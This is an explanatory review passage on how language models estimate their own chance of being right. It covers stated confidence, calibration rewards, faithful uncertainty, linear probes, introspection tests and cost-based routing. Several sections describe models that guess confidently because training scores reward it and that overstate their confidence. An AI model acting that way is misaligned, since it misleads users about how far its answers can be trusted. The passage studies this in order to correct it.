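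Most of the gain from stated confidence was in calibration. To test how well each kind of confidence ranks answers, Tian and colleagues measured accuracy on the remaining answers as a system drops its least confident ones. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 0.937 on trivia and its sampled confidence 0.950, where 1 is best. On science, stated confidence was slightly ahead, at 0.843 against 0.820. It had a clear lead only on misconceptions, where repeated sampling tends to produce the same false belief. The calibration gain wasn't universal either, since Claude 1's stated confidence on science questions was worse calibrated than agreement among its samples.

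These results seem to conflict with the correlation of 0.04 that Yax and colleagues found between stated percentages and accuracy, but their test was much harsher. The models were smaller and had been compressed to fit on one processor. The instruction-tuned ones received plain text instead of their usual chat format. Each model also had to give its percentage without answering the question, whereas most of Tian and colleagues' prompts asked for an answer as well. The 0.04 is therefore a poor guide to how well a large chatbot would do.

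Larger and newer models still have this problem, however. Commercial models were overconfident on average in the 2026 study by Michael and colleagues. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding by Mei and colleagues that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, can become more overconfident as they reason for longer, although reflecting on their own uncertainty can also improve their calibration.

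### Why training rewards guessing

If an exam gives zero for both wrong answers and blanks, a student who doesn't know an answer loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models are in the same position. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A developer who wants to rank high on a leaderboard therefore has a reason to build a model that always guesses.

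In their account, some false statements arise even earlier, when a model learns to imitate text. If it can't distinguish a false statement from a fact, it will sometimes produce the false one. Test scoring then encourages the model to keep doing so. They propose changing how the main existing benchmarks score uncertain answers, since adding one more hallucination test would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

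The usual way of training reasoning models has the same flaw. The model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues point out that a lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. If the model also states a confidence percentage, it doesn't affect the reward, so the reward does nothing to make that percentage accurate.

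They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards it answered 63% of the test questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its expected calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, which is what a model would get if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer and got 37% of them wrong.

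### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward so that the stated confidence counts. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence that the model states, between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

The first term pays for a right answer. The second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

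p[1 − (q − 1)²] + (1 − p)(−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q. The quantity it subtracts is never negative and is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. It then earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

If a model has a 55% chance of being right with "Canberra" and a 35% chance with "Sydney", it scores 0.30 on average by answering Canberra and stating 55% confidence. Its average score drops to 0.14 if it states 95% instead, and to 0.12 if it answers Sydney and accurately states 35%.

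Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could answer "a teapot", state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score, while an honest answer of Canberra would receive a penalty of about 0.25. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that reward only calibration encourage such answers. Under the full reward, the teapot earns 0, less than the 0.30 for Canberra. Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalties, and with it an honest answer of Canberra would earn about −0.14, less than the teapot's 0.

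Any given answer is either right or wrong, so the probability p can be interpreted as the share of right answers among the cases that the model can't tell apart. The reward favors accurate reports of that share, but it doesn't give the model any information it lacks.

Damani and colleagues tested the method by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 multi-step questions. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so a well-calibrated model had to notice the missing evidence. They compared the result with ordinary training and with several ways of adding a confidence estimate afterwards. The last two columns give averages over six other question sets.

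| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Stated, calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second full-size model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

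Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1% with the calibration reward and 63.0% without it. The stated confidence also did better than the linear probe, the simplest kind of self-assessment component. However, Damani and colleagues tested the probe only on the last layer, and the model's training had not encouraged it to represent its own uncertainty there. On the familiar questions, the token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than the newly trained confidence did. The main fault of the token probabilities was miscalibration, which a record of past results can correct.

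The results on mathematics were less favourable. The calibration reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a second full-size model trained to judge the answers did equally well on that measure and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

The model trained with the new reward also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, its calibration error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write such an analysis barely helped, as its error stayed at 0.34.

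A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. On unfamiliar questions, the total often exceeded 100% because the model assigned fairly high confidence to contradictory answers.

### Matching confidence to consistency

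Under another approach, a model's stated confidence only has to match its behaviour. If a model answers "Canberra" in 60% of samples, it should say it is about 60% sure. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) calls this faithful calibration, to distinguish it from agreement with the facts.

In one training method, the model writes several responses to a question and states its confidence in every sentence. Sampling shows how consistently the model would make each claim, and the reward is higher when the stated confidence is close to this consistency. Smaller rewards for correctness, factual calibration and format keep the model from getting worse in other ways.

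In a further step, called "metacognitive feedback", the model also predicts what share of its sentences will have a faithful confidence. If the true share is F and the prediction is G, the method computes Z = 1 − (F − G)². Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that are better than average for the same question, and this method multiplies the faithfulness part of that boost by 1 + Z. If three of four sentences are faithful, F is 0.75, so a prediction of 0.75 doubles that part and a prediction of 0.25 multiplies it by 1.75. Responses that are less faithful than average get no multiplier, so the model can't gain from correctly predicting that it did badly.

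Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 trivia questions and tested them on ten sets that included science and mathematics. On their faithfulness scale of 0 to 1, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with the multiplier, but scored 0.51 after the same reinforcement learning without it. The multiplier added less for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 0.84 with the multiplier.

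Three frontier models were also scored on the uncertainty they expressed in words, after a prompt designed to make them more faithful. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. So small models with special training can describe their own consistency better than much larger models without it.

Consistency itself was only a moderate guide to the truth for these frontier models. Using it as the estimate gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a Brier score of 0.15 at 78% accuracy, while repeating "78%" on every question would have scored about 0.17. This comparison is rough because both figures are averages over ten question sets. For Llama, the Brier score of this estimate was 0.26 with the multiplier and 0.20 without it, so training for faithfulness can make factual calibration somewhat worse.

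A model that answers "Sydney" 19 times out of 20 and says it is 95% sure is perfectly faithful, and it is still wrong.

### What a model learns when it trains to predict its accuracy

Training on marked answers might avoid this, because the model would learn to predict accuracy itself. Yax and colleagues trained their ten open-weight models this way and then examined what the models had learned.

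The questions came from a general collection covering subjects from law to physics, a medical collection, and a set of arithmetic problems generated for the study. The training data excluded whole topics, which were used for testing. The medical test, for example, covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. The arithmetic test covered multiplication by a single digit, but the models had trained on multiplication by longer numbers and on easy addition and subtraction, so the test questions closely resembled the training ones.

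For each question, researchers compared the trained estimate with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option, and consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are on any one option. Suppose a question about Australia's capital has four options, and the model gives 94% to Canberra and 2% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.94 and its consistency is 0.79. If it instead gives 94% to Sydney and 2% to each of the others, including Canberra, its accuracy is 0.02 but its consistency is still 0.79. An estimate that follows consistency would be the same in both cases.

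On the medical questions, the trained estimate for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Plotted against accuracy, the estimates formed a U, because they were high where the model was reliably right and often high where it was reliably wrong. They never fell below 25%, the score for blind guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was far lower because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

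On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so it had learned which sums it would get wrong. This ability did not carry over to other subjects. After training on arithmetic, models gave estimates that followed consistency on medicine and general subjects. Estimates from models trained on those subjects also followed consistency on every subject, including arithmetic.

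Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close a question is to the training data. They used a separate model to measure how similar in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to its 100 nearest training questions. The less similar they were, the more the estimate resembled consistency (a correlation of 0.49). The order of learning fits this explanation. Early in training, the estimates followed consistency on every subject, though only very briefly on arithmetic. Later, the models learned their accuracy on individual training questions, which looks like memorisation and did not help on new medical or general topics.

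Consistency may be easy to find at the end of the network, where the model is about to output the very probabilities that define it, so Yax and colleagues retrained all the models with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy dropped from 0.73 to 0.55, but the estimates still followed consistency on medicine and general subjects. The special ability on arithmetic largely disappeared. Information about consistency is thus present well before the output, while knowledge of particular strengths and weaknesses seems to depend on the later layers.

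A model can judge its competence from how settled its answer is, a signal available on any subject, or it can learn from its past results where it tends to fail, as an outside observer could. Neither signal reveals a false belief on an unfamiliar subject. Training text contains errors, and a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal sign of the difference.

The 0.73 average also looks less impressive because it includes the arithmetic tests. Still, the limit may matter less for stronger models, because consistency is a better estimate of accuracy when a model's settled answers are right more often. Yax and colleagues tested only small, compressed models on multiple-choice questions, without written reasoning, and a model that reasons in writing might catch some of its confident mistakes.

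### Do models observe themselves at all?

A model's estimate of its own competence could rest on privileged knowledge, or the model could judge the question as any well-informed outsider would. Privileged knowledge here means information about the model's own success that is in its hidden states and unavailable to anyone outside. Introspection researchers try to distinguish these possibilities, usually by asking models about their own behaviour or internal states.

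Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. According to the summary by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a model predicted itself better than another model that had the same information about it. That suggests privileged knowledge, but the model may only be simulating itself. If asked for the second letter of the answer it would give about Australia's capital, a model can arrive at "Canberra" in its forward pass and pick out the "a". It can do this without any insight into its own workings, because it is the same model that would give the answer.

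In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in commercial and open-weight models without special training. The tasks included predicting a particular word of the model's own future response, or the side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. The models had to reply immediately, so they couldn't write out a trial response first. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one). Their predictions were still often wrong, with scores on the word task ranging from 38% to 60%.

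This kind of self-prediction doesn't solve the problem of confident errors. A model that always answers "Sydney" could predict its answer perfectly without being any better at judging whether that answer is correct.

Singh and colleagues question whether some other experiments show privileged knowledge. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a pattern in the model's hidden states. They show the model some sentences with their groups and ask it to sort new ones. The model could succeed by introspecting on its hidden states, but it could also succeed using only the content of the sentences, for example if one group contains mostly descriptions of wrongdoing.

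To check this, Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. The probes therefore had information about the words but not about what the model did with them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes matched or exceeded the model's own accuracy. In another test, the researchers defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would reach by always naming the larger group.

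They repeated the check on an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models report whether their own knowledge or a contradicting text influences them more. Llama 3 70B had classified the strength of its own knowledge correctly 46% of the time. A probe given only the embeddings of two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%.

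When a probe succeeds at the same task, the model's success is no longer evidence of introspection, even though the probe's success doesn't prove that the model used the same cues. The same doubt applies to estimates of competence, since hard questions often look hard. A stricter criterion for introspection also requires that an outsider couldn't do as well with no more computation.

Lindsey (2025) avoided this problem by adding a pattern that represents a concept to the activity inside Anthropic's Claude models, then asking whether they noticed anything. They sometimes did, and they could not have inferred it from the prompt. However, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models in such experiments detect that something is odd but cannot identify the concept.

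Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting by comparing normal trials and trials with an injected concept with trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in the prompt-only trials, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. Their reports seem to depend on whether their current state is unusual, whatever the cause. This doesn't settle the question for Claude, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the model that Lindsey used.

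They count a model as introspecting only if it represents its own states as its own. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeds a threshold would not qualify, however often it was right. Such a rule would be enough for estimating competence, as long as the number tends to be high when the model is about to make a mistake.

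## How can a small component predict success before the model answers?

Developers can fit a linear probe to marked examples instead of guessing which internal number to watch. The probe produces its estimate before the model writes the first word of its answer.

### Building a linear probe

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives complete instructions for building such a probe. The example below follows the same steps with invented numbers, only four questions, and hidden states of two numbers instead of a few thousand.

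A developer starts with questions whose answers are known, including many that the backbone gets right and many that it gets wrong. The developer fits the probe on one part of these questions, uses another part to choose between versions of the probe, and saves the rest for a final test.

The backbone then answers each question several times, and a person or a program marks each answer right or wrong. The label for each question depends on how people will use the system. If the system will give a single sampled answer, the label is the share of answers that are right. If it will take a majority vote among five answers, the label is whether the vote is right. When the task is to write a computer program, the label can be whether any of five attempts works.

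A chat model's prompt ends with a few fixed tokens after the question, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The hidden states of these tokens also reflect the whole question, so the developer saves them too, at every layer.

| Capital of | Hidden state | Right answers out of 10 | Estimate after one step | Estimate after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 1) | 10 | 77% | 95% |
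| Australia | (1, −1) | 6 | 59% | 65% |
| Burkina Faso | (−1, 1) | 3 | 41% | 35% |
| Kazakhstan | (−2, −1) | 1 | 23% | 5% |

Logistic regression finds the weights. If s is the share of right answers to a question and p is the probe's estimate, it looks for the weights with the lowest total of

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

over all questions. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the probe does best by estimating the true share. Both weights start at zero, which makes every estimate 50%. Each step then changes a weight by the average of (s − p) times the matching number in the hidden state. For the first weight, the first step is

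[0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−1) + (−0.4) × (−2)] / 4 = 0.525.

The second weight becomes 0.15. After many steps, the weights settle at about 1.19 and 0.57. The estimates still differ a little from the true shares because two weights can't fit four questions exactly. For a new question with hidden state (0.5, 1), the weighted sum is about 1.17 and the estimate is 76%.

Real probes have thousands of weights. When there are fewer training questions than weights, a probe can usually match every label in its training data, even if the labels are random. Logistic regression therefore usually includes a penalty on large weights, and the developer tries several penalty strengths.

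The developer must also choose a layer and a token position. With 28 layers, five positions and eight penalty strengths, the developer fits 1,120 probes and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the second part of the questions, the validation set. The best of so many probes is partly lucky, so its validation score is too high. The best probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, scored 0.89 in validation and 0.85 in the final test on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The drop was much larger for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, whose AUROC on school word problems at medium effort fell from 0.92 to 0.63.

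The last step is to check calibration. Suppose the backbone correctly answers 75% of the validation questions for which the probe's estimate is 90%, and 25% of those for which it is 10%. Then the probe's estimates are too extreme. Platt scaling, a common correction, replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b), where z is the probe's weighted sum, and fits a and b to the validation results. Here a = 0.5 and b = 0 turn 90% into 75% and 10% into 25%. The questions stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

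### An early version that retrained the whole model

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues built a predecessor of these probes that estimated P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. A small added output, called a head, gave the estimate at the last token of the question. To train it, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which has the same effect as a label of two thirds.

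The head was small, but they trained the entire model along with it. As with the experiments by Yax and colleagues, the results therefore provide little evidence about what a probe can find in a frozen model.

They tested the 52-billion-parameter version on new trivia questions and on other tasks. The table compares training on trivia alone with broader training that also covered arithmetic, missing words and programs. Neither kind of training included the school maths problems.

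| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Short programs | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

On trivia, P(IK) was also very well calibrated. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia ranked the questions well, but its probability estimates were inaccurate. Broader training cut the Brier score to about a fifth of its previous value. On missing words, the trivia-only version gave low estimates for almost every question. Its Brier score was 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always estimating 50%.

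After training on trivia alone, the estimates on new tasks were mostly too low. Broader training changed the estimates on the school maths problems from too low to too high. Without marked answers from the new task, a developer wouldn't know whether to raise or lower the estimates.

P(IK) changed sensibly with information in the prompt, although its training had used no such material. The estimate was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when an encyclopedia article about the Idaho hall of fame preceded the question. Partial solutions to maths problems also raised the estimate, and longer ones raised it more. Partial solutions that led to a wrong answer still raised it, but less than good ones did. Those copied from a different problem lowered it.

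### Facts transfer better than word problems

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) left the backbone frozen and used an even simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model got right and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. The result is a direction, and a question's score is how far its hidden state lies along it. In the invented example, if France and Australia count as right and the other two as wrong, the averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The direction is (3, 0), so only the first number in the hidden state affects the score.

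They fitted this probe on trivia questions for six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on trivia and five other kinds of question. They compared it with each model's stated confidence and with a text classifier that received a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the AUROC range across the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
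|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Single sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The probe was fitted only on trivia, but it also predicted success well on sums such as 927 plus 855. On word problems, which require several steps, it did no better than chance. The models had to answer these without written working and got only 11% to 44% right. A probe fitted on word problems classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on word problems, but not along the direction that works for trivia.

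The text classifier was slightly better than the probe on trivia for most models, but worse on birth years, cities and sums for all of them. These results alone don't establish how far the probe's predictions depend on information about the model rather than the question.

Fitting the probe on about 160 graded questions gave reasonable results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. Probes on early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer for trivia was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, so no simple rule can replace searching for it. The best layer also depends on the task. For sums, the 70-billion-parameter model's AUROC would have been 0.98 at layer 32, compared with 0.84 at the layer chosen on trivia.

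Some models answered "I don't know" without being told they could, and the probe gave these questions its lowest scores. It also gave some of its highest scores to questions that models answered confidently but incorrectly. For example, Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892, which is ten years too late.

As with P(IK), good ranking on a new subject did not guarantee a usable threshold. For Ministral 8B, the probe fitted on trivia ranked questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.84. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used it to predict whether the model would answer each question correctly, with a cutoff chosen on trivia, its accuracy was 50%. A probe and cutoff fitted on cities reached 77%.

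### Predicting success in mathematics and programming

Success on word problems is easier to predict when the model can write out its working and the probe trains on mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Their main measure for mathematics is the average AUROC across MATH, the word problems of GSM8K, and the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

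The probe scored 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B when the model gave one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next token. A classifier given only which words the question contained scored 0.64, and one given only the question's length scored 0.61. The probe's average includes an unreliable score for AIME, because the model solved only 2 of the 30 problems. But the probe also scored 0.84 on the 5,000 MATH problems alone, so the result doesn't depend on AIME.

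For programming tasks, success meant that at least one of five attempts worked. The probes for two Qwen coding models scored 0.90 and 0.91, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for predictions based only on the words of the question. The probes for GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.67 to 0.71.

As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its accuracy on MATH increased from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's average AUROC dropped from 0.78 to 0.64. This pattern was less consistent on the separate test sets.

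| AUROC of the linear probe | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Average of the three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC (2,975 problems) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The probe did no worse on MATH. About four fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME, where the model failed only 2 of the 30 problems at high effort. The AUROC of 0.38 compares those two failures with the 28 successes, so it could have been very different if one of the failures had been on another problem.

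The same two failures explain the apparent success of a non-linear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden neurons. It averaged 0.76 at high effort, which Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret as a partial recovery of the lost information. But it beat the linear probe only on AIME, where it scored 0.86 against 0.38, and did slightly worse on MATH and clearly worse on GSM8K.

The AMC problems, which come from competitions for American school students, provide better evidence that high effort makes success harder to predict. On almost 3,000 of these problems, the AUROC fell steadily as effort increased, while accuracy rose from 60% to 84%.

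These problems also come with a human difficulty rating, estimated from many students' results. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict this rating and another to predict the model's own success rate. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. Noise may explain part of the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, whose success rates come from only five attempts per problem. It is a weaker explanation for the Qwen models, for which the correlation reached only 0.64 even with 50 attempts per problem.

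The correlation between the estimates of GPT-OSS-20B's difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. At every effort level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. The probe was therefore not just detecting what people find hard, though it might still have been picking up other features of the question.

### Why longer reasoning makes success harder to foresee

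The model produces the hidden state at the end of the prompt before it starts reasoning. When it names a capital immediately, the forward pass that produces this hidden state has already done most of the computation. When it reasons for thousands of tokens, it may make a mistake, or catch one, long after the component has given its estimate. The model samples each of those tokens partly at random, so even a perfect estimate made before the answer can't determine whether the model will succeed in a close case.

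Reasoning also tends to remove the failures that are easiest to predict. Suppose a component divides 100 problems into 30 that look hard and 70 that look easy. With little reasoning, the model fails 15 of the hard-looking problems and 5 of the easy-looking ones, so its accuracy is 80% and the component's AUROC is 0.78. With more reasoning, it fails 5 of the hard-looking problems and 3 of the easy-looking ones, so accuracy rises to 92% but the AUROC drops to 0.68. The component's division of the problems is unchanged, but the AUROC drops because the remaining failures are less related to how hard a problem looks.

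Something like this probably happened on the AMC problems. The classifier that used only the words of each problem also got worse as effort rose, from 0.69 to 0.63. It doesn't use hidden states, so a change in them can't explain its decline.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also emphasise that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, including those it could solve reliably, and that this tendency grew with reasoning effort. They argue that reasoning strengthens a signal of how hard people find a problem, which is separate from the model's own chance of failure. The pattern fits the lower AUROC but doesn't show that one causes the other.

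A comparison of related models also suggests that reasoning can make success harder to predict. On MATH, the probe scored 0.85 for the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B, 0.84 for the version tuned to follow instructions, and 0.74 for the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. But longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since the probe's score for GPT-OSS-20B on the same problems stayed at about 0.85 when the model reasoned for longer.

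### Using the estimates to choose a model

With a probe for each of several models, a router can compare their chances before any of them answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues send each question to the model with the highest value of

estimated success − λ × cost,

where cost is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has an estimate of 80% and a cost of 0.1, while an expensive one has 92% and a cost of 1. With λ = 0.1 the values are 0.79 and 0.82, so the expensive model answers. With λ = 0.2 they are 0.78 and 0.72, and the cheap one does.

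In a test of the rule, a router chose among five options: GPT-OSS-20B at each level of effort, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the DeepSeek-trained model. Each model answered by majority vote over five attempts. On MATH, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort scored 92.0% for $40 at commercial prices. The router scored 92.1% for about $12.60, a saving of nearly 70%, including the cost of having every model read every question. When the router ignored cost, it scored 93.1%, higher than any single model, for about $26.

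However, most of the 70% was available without a router. GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort scored 91.4% for $11.78. The closest router setting scored 91.7% for $10.35. That is 12% cheaper, but the 0.3-point difference in score could be chance on 5,000 problems. A router that perfectly predicted which models would succeed would have scored 95.7% for about $6.40, so better estimates could still bring a large gain.

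On AIME, the router matched the best model's 93% accuracy at about 35% lower cost, though on only 30 problems. On GSM8K, the router did not help because Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already cheap and as accurate as any other model in the pool.

### A special token for self-assessment

A linear probe has to use hidden states that the backbone computes to predict the next token. Retraining the backbone can make these states more informative for self-assessment, but it may also change the answers. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to adapt the computation for this purpose without affecting the answers.

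The method relies on how language models handle a prompt. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a stage called prefilling, and stores intermediate results for each token in a memory called the key–value cache. It then draws on this memory to generate each token of the answer.

IntroLM appends special tokens to the end of the prompt. They can draw on everything before them, and a linear classifier turns their final hidden states into an estimate of success. These tokens also have their own small additions to the backbone's weights. Where a layer normally multiplies a hidden state h by a table of weights W, it computes

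h**W** for an ordinary token, and h**W** + h**BA** for a special token.

Training changes only the thin tables **B** and **A**, the classifier, and the input numbers for the special tokens. If **W** has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while **B** and **A** with a width of 32 hold about 262,000 together. IntroLM adds such tables to only some parts of each layer, and they make up less than 1% of the model.

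Adding special tokens to the end of the prompt doesn't change the answer. A token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so the special tokens don't affect the prompt's hidden states. IntroLM also leaves the special tokens out of the key–value cache and starts the answer from the last ordinary token, so the answer can't depend on them.

Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues tested IntroLM on Qwen3-8B using general questions, HotpotQA questions (which require combining facts from several passages), and real chat prompts. The table compares IntroLM's AUROC with that of DeBERTa, a separate text classifier with 435 million parameters, and with that of the same linear classifier applied to the last ordinary token of the prompt.

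| Estimator | General questions | HotpotQA | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifier | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Linear classifier on the last ordinary token | 0.87 | 0.81 | not reported |
| IntroLM | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The headline results, an AUROC of about 0.90 and a 14-point lead over the text classifier, come from different tests. The 0.90 is for chat, where the lead was only 4 points. Chat responses counted as successes if another language model gave them at least 8 out of 10, which is a looser standard than correctness. The 14-point lead is for HotpotQA, whose prompts average about 1,500 tokens. Text classifiers of this type commonly read only 512 tokens, which may explain part of their poor result. That limit doesn't explain the 13-point lead on general questions, which average about 300 tokens.

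Most of IntroLM's lead over the text classifier came from reading the backbone. On general questions, a simple linear classifier that did this scored 11 points higher than the text classifier, and IntroLM's special tokens and added weights contributed another 2. On HotpotQA they contributed 5, so they seem more useful for long prompts. The added weights are essential to this gain. With the special tokens alone, the AUROC on general questions was 0.857, slightly below the linear classifier's 0.871.

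IntroLM doesn't need the whole network. It still reached 0.88 on general questions with only the first 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, but dropped to 0.81 with 18 layers.

For routing, Qwen3-8B processes the prompt and IntroLM estimates the model's chance of success. If the estimate is above a threshold, Qwen3-8B goes on to answer, using the memory it built while processing the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes to Qwen3-32B, which starts from the beginning. At equal reliability, this router called the larger model 30% to 41% less often on average than one based on the text classifier, and up to 50% less often. Total response time fell by 15% to 18% on average, and by up to about a third.

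"Reliability" here assumes that the larger model is always right, so a question that both models get wrong counts as a success if the router passes it to the larger model. The figures are still useful for comparing routers, but they are weak evidence of how many answers users would find correct.

### Estimating success without training

In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask the model whether it can answer and use the probability of "yes", as Fu and colleagues do. Normally that probability comes only from the last layer at the last token. Their method, Internal Confidence, needs no marked questions or fitting. It also applies the model's final conversion from hidden states to token probabilities at earlier layers and tokens, which gives many values for the probability of "yes".

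It then takes a weighted average of these values. A layer's weight is proportional to e^(−d²), where d is its distance from the last layer. The last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and the one before that 1%. It weights the tokens by the same formula. The whole calculation takes one forward pass and doesn't require the model to write anything.

The mean AUROC across trivia, science questions and school maths problems was 0.60 for Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5 14B. Using only the last layer and token gave 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61, so averaging across layers and tokens helped the two larger models. It also reduced the average calibration error for Llama and Qwen, but raised it from 0.075 to 0.127 for Phi-3.

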